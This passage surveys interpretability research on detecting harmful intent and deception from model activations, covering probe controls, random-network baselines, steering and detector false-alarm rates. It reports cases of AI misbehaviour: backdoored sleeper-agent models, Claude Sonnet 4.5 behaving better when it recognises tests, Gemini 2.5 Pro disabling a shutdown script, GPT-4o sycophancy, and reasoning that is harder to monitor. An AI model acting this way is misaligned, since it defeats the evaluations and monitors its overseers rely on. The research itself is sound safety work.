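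Shone and Dunlap looked for individual neurons in open models that could detect harmful text, without training anything or using labelled examples. A Claude agent or a similarity search chose the neurons based on the passages that activated them most, their automated descriptions, and J-lens readings of their output vectors. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

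The neurons beat keyword search, which is decent evidence that they respond to more than a list of alarming words. A search for "kill", for example, would flag a programmer's question about how to kill a process, and a good detector should not. But the trained classifiers had labels and the neurons didn't, so comparing them shows more about which method saves work than about whether activations contain something that the words don't. Harmfulness is also a property of the text, so a neuron that recognises a recipe for a bomb doesn't show whether the model is willing to provide one.

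The detector in *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) comes closer to reading an intention. It uses the activations of "safety neurons" to predict, before the model starts its response, whether the response will contain harmful content. As with predicting which tool a model will use, the request alone may be enough to predict this, so an informative test would use requests that look equally harmful but that the model treats differently.

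Reading activations is probably most useful when nobody knows which words to look for. In 2024, Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* tried to detect models with backdoors from linear features in the residual stream, on the idea that it may be very hard for a model to be deceptive without "thinking" about deception. Someone who knew the trigger could search the prompt for it, but in practice the people defending against a backdoor won't know it.

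### Paraphrases, translations and shuffled labels

If a probe passes a paraphrase test, its readings don't depend on particular words, or on grammar if the paraphrases also change the grammar. They could still depend on the topic, which paraphrasing doesn't change. For example, a probe that gives every sentence about goldfish a low score would pass every paraphrase test.

Each paraphrase needs to be paired with a sentence that keeps most of the words but reverses the claim. Suppose a probe gives "Goldfish remember for months" a score of −2.0 and a paraphrase −1.8. If "Goldfish remember for seconds" scores −1.9, the probe is tracking the topic rather than the claim. If it scores +2.1, the probe distinguishes the claims, although it may still label the wrong one as true.

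Translation replaces nearly all the tokens and, between distant languages, much of the grammar. It preserves the topic and the claim's reputation, since people can repeat the same myth in many languages. A probe's failure to transfer between languages is harder to interpret than a success. In Doshi and colleagues' experiments, probes transferred poorly between two artificial languages even though the network represented both with a similar geometry. Likewise, a probe could miss a lie in Serbian because the probe is bad, even if the model's representation is good.

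Researchers use shuffled labels to check whether a probe has so many adjustable numbers that it can fit almost any labels. An activation in a model such as Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, and a linear probe has an adjustable weight for each. With only 500 training statements, the probe can almost always separate the "true" ones from the "false" ones perfectly, even if a researcher assigned the labels by tossing a coin, so a perfect score on those statements is not evidence that the model distinguishes true from false.

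Testing a probe on new statements is fairer, unless they are about the same things as the statements it was trained on. If a researcher gives each city a random label and uses it for every statement about that city, the probe can do well on new statements just by recognising the cities. Its score then shows how much of its accuracy with the real labels could also come from recognising cities.

This control can't detect a property that coincides with truth in the real data. It wouldn't have exposed the probe that learned how often "Paris" and "France" occur together, because shuffling the labels breaks their link to co-occurrence as well as to truth. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out more generally in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes detect correlations and need carefully chosen data. Choosing the statements well does more to separate truth from correlated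 properties than any correction afterward.

### The same method on an untrained network

A network with random parameters has learned nothing, so it has no beliefs or intentions. If an interpretability method gives similar results for such a network and for a trained model, those results can't be evidence of anything the trained model learned.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this check on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They made untrained counterparts by replacing each parameter matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. In other versions, they kept the trained word vectors and randomised the rest, or used the parameters from before Pythia's first training step. They trained an SAE on each network's activations.

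Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 random features from each SAE. The same model then read examples with certain tokens marked and judged from the description whether the marked tokens activated the feature. In the largest Pythia, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, though the random networks did worse in small models such as Pythia-70M. Scores were close to chance in one control, where the researchers fed a trained model a fresh random vector in place of every token, so that the same word had a different vector each time it appeared.

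Heap and colleagues leave open why random networks do so well. One possibility is that text already consists of rare, distinct items, and random layers mostly preserve that structure. The layers scramble the vector for "serendipitous", but a feature can still detect the scrambled version.

The features themselves differed in a way that the scores didn't capture. The researchers measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. If $p_v$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $v$, the spread is the entropy

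$$-\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

A feature that responds only to "lie" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 2.08. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, so later features depended less on any single token. In the random networks, entropy tended to be lower and didn't rise with depth.

A feature that responds to the token "lie" could get an accurate description, and perhaps the label "deception", even in a network that has never been trained, so a high description score is not evidence that a model represents deception. The rise in entropy is better evidence that the trained models had learned something more abstract. But grammar also has to be learned, so a feature that appears only in trained networks may still be syntactic.

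Truth probes could be tested the same way. If a probe reached 70% on an untrained network and 73% on the trained one, almost all its success would come from the tokens. But results from one kind of data may not carry over to another. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess, where SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. They suggest that useful ideas in chess, such as a knight fork, needn't be rare in the way words are.

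### Changing the state and watching what follows

Researchers need to intervene on the state to show that the model uses it, because none of these controls can show that. Even a successful edit may only make certain words more likely. The best evidence is therefore a change in output that shares no words with the content of the edited state, as in Herrmann and Levinstein's umbrella example. In the goldfish case, pushing the state towards "true" should change the schedule of hoop lessons. The researcher should also test a random vector of the same length for comparison, because a large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model.

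Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reports in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a vector for awareness of being evaluated, and the rate rose to about 8%.

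That is good evidence that the 0% partly reflected the test setting, but weaker evidence about how the model behaves in real use, because the subtraction only partly removed the awareness and may have altered other things. The result is useful whether or not the model "believed" it was in a test, since either way the 0% couldn't be taken at face value.

Readings of intention can often be checked without examining the model's activations. In another case from the same post, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal. According to the prompt, the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, in some cases even after the instruction "please let us shut you down". A monitor could easily have labelled this as an intention to avoid shutdown.

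The DeepMind researchers first read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model complied every time. A strong drive to survive should have persisted despite that change. The model could still have a weak preference for survival that gives way to clear instructions, but the simplest explanation doesn't require one.

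### Rare lies and frequent alarms

Suppose a detector has passed all of these tests. It catches 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags only 1% of honest ones, and 1 answer in 1,000 is deceptive. In 100,000 answers there are 100 deceptive ones, of which it catches 95. There are also 99,900 honest ones, and 1% of those is 999. So 95 of the 1,094 alarms are right, or about 9%. By Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{deceptive} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 0.087$$

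The flags are excellent for choosing which answers a person should read. Someone who checks only flagged answers finds a deceptive one about 87 times as often as someone who picks at random. But a single flag doesn't prove that the model lied, because only 9% of flagged answers are deceptive.

For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to just under 0.1%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a researcher would need to test about 3,000 honest answers without a single false alarm, and many probe studies test far fewer.

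Requiring two detectors to agree helps if they make different mistakes. If their error rates are the same as before and their errors are independent, both would flag about 90 deceptive answers and 10 honest ones, so 90% of the alarms would be correct. If both react to old-fashioned wording, they will mostly raise the same false alarms, and the share of correct alarms will stay close to 9%. In 2024, Anthropic gave a similar reason for its interest in classifiers that use activations. Their failures might not be strongly correlated with those of fine-tuning and system prompts, so developers could combine these methods.

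The 1% false alarm rate is also an average, and the errors can fall mostly on texts that share a surface property. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 answers are fiction and they produce all 999 false alarms. The detector then wrongly flags about a fifth of honest fiction and nothing else. If lies are no more common in fiction than elsewhere, the detector raises about 90 alarms outside fiction, all of them correct. This example is extreme, but some deception probes have flagged harmless creative writing. Finding out which texts set off a detector can improve it more than raising its overall accuracy would.

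I would trust the 95% less than the 1%, because honest answers are easy to collect, while deceptive ones usually come from models that researchers have instructed or trained to lie. A model that deceives for its own reasons may have different internal states. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a lie detector that only catches explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". That detector would do extremely well on a benchmark full of admissions but miss strategic deception.

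### What are such readings good for?

In response to problems like these, Nanda's team stopped aiming for a nearly complete understanding of how networks compute. It now recommends starting from a task with a measurable outcome and trying the simplest methods first, including prompting the model and reading its written reasoning.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were a large part of the reason. Nanda's team had predicted that a probe built on SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, because its parts would be interpretable, but it mostly didn't. Anthropic's 2024 results on detecting requests about bioweapons were slightly more favourable to SAE features, which helped in some situations, but raw activations were also a strong baseline. Nanda's team still considers SAEs useful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for, but thinks researchers who already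 know what they want to study do better to build a dataset for it.

Researchers can plant a goal or behaviour in a model and test whether an investigator finds it. This gives them a known correct answer, which they lack when they ask what an ordinary model intends. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. In a similar test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that AI agents with natural language autoencoders outperformed those without them. These results support using readings as leads, but they don't guarantee that the same tools would find a goal that nobody planted.

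Christopher Potts is more optimistic about the field as a whole. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he replies to critics who think neural networks are too complex to understand. He argues that they should be easier to study than living things, which biologists haven't given up on, because people designed these networks and can inspect every part of them. But he concedes that he had no example of interpretability succeeding in safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it through post-training and changes to the system prompt, without using the model's activations as far as the public knows.

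If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on a huge amount of adversarial testing in the near term and invest in activation analysis to support it. He expects behavioural tests to fail eventually, as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial.

Written reasoning seems to be becoming a less complete record of how models solve problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team has therefore moved towards work with a more immediate use, including monitors that read activations directly. Reading the written reasoning settled the Gemini case with little effort. If models write down less of their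 reasoning, this method will settle fewer cases, and activation readings will be harder to check, because written reasoning has often been the best independent evidence of what a model was doing.

Another objection is that the results depend on the prompts that researchers happen to study. In a post, testingthewaters proposes that an explanation of a model's behaviour should be more informative than just reading the prompt, and suggests testing explanations on unusual texts, including gibberish, jailbreaks, tokens that make models malfunction, and random processes that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. Random processes would be a particularly good test of latent-state beliefs, because a researcher can calculate the correct belief and compare it with the reading.

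This objection applies even to the neuron for French text. In an older online debate, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a sceptic points out that the neuron may do something else entirely that only happens in French text. The other participant agrees that its role is probably more subtle. The original study looked for it only in European Parliament proceedings. There are also several such neurons, and some matter far more than others.

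The sceptic also doubts that an explanation of most of a model's performance would cover the part that matters. Basic syntax accounts for a large share of the improvement in next-token loss. By the sceptic's rough estimate, an explanation that captured less than 98% of GPT-4's advantage over simple word statistics would describe a model no better than GPT-3.5. The missing 2% could include whatever made GPT-4 more capable, and perhaps more dangerous. The other participant replies that much of the difference may lie in a few crucial places, and that researchers could study those directly without explaining everything else.
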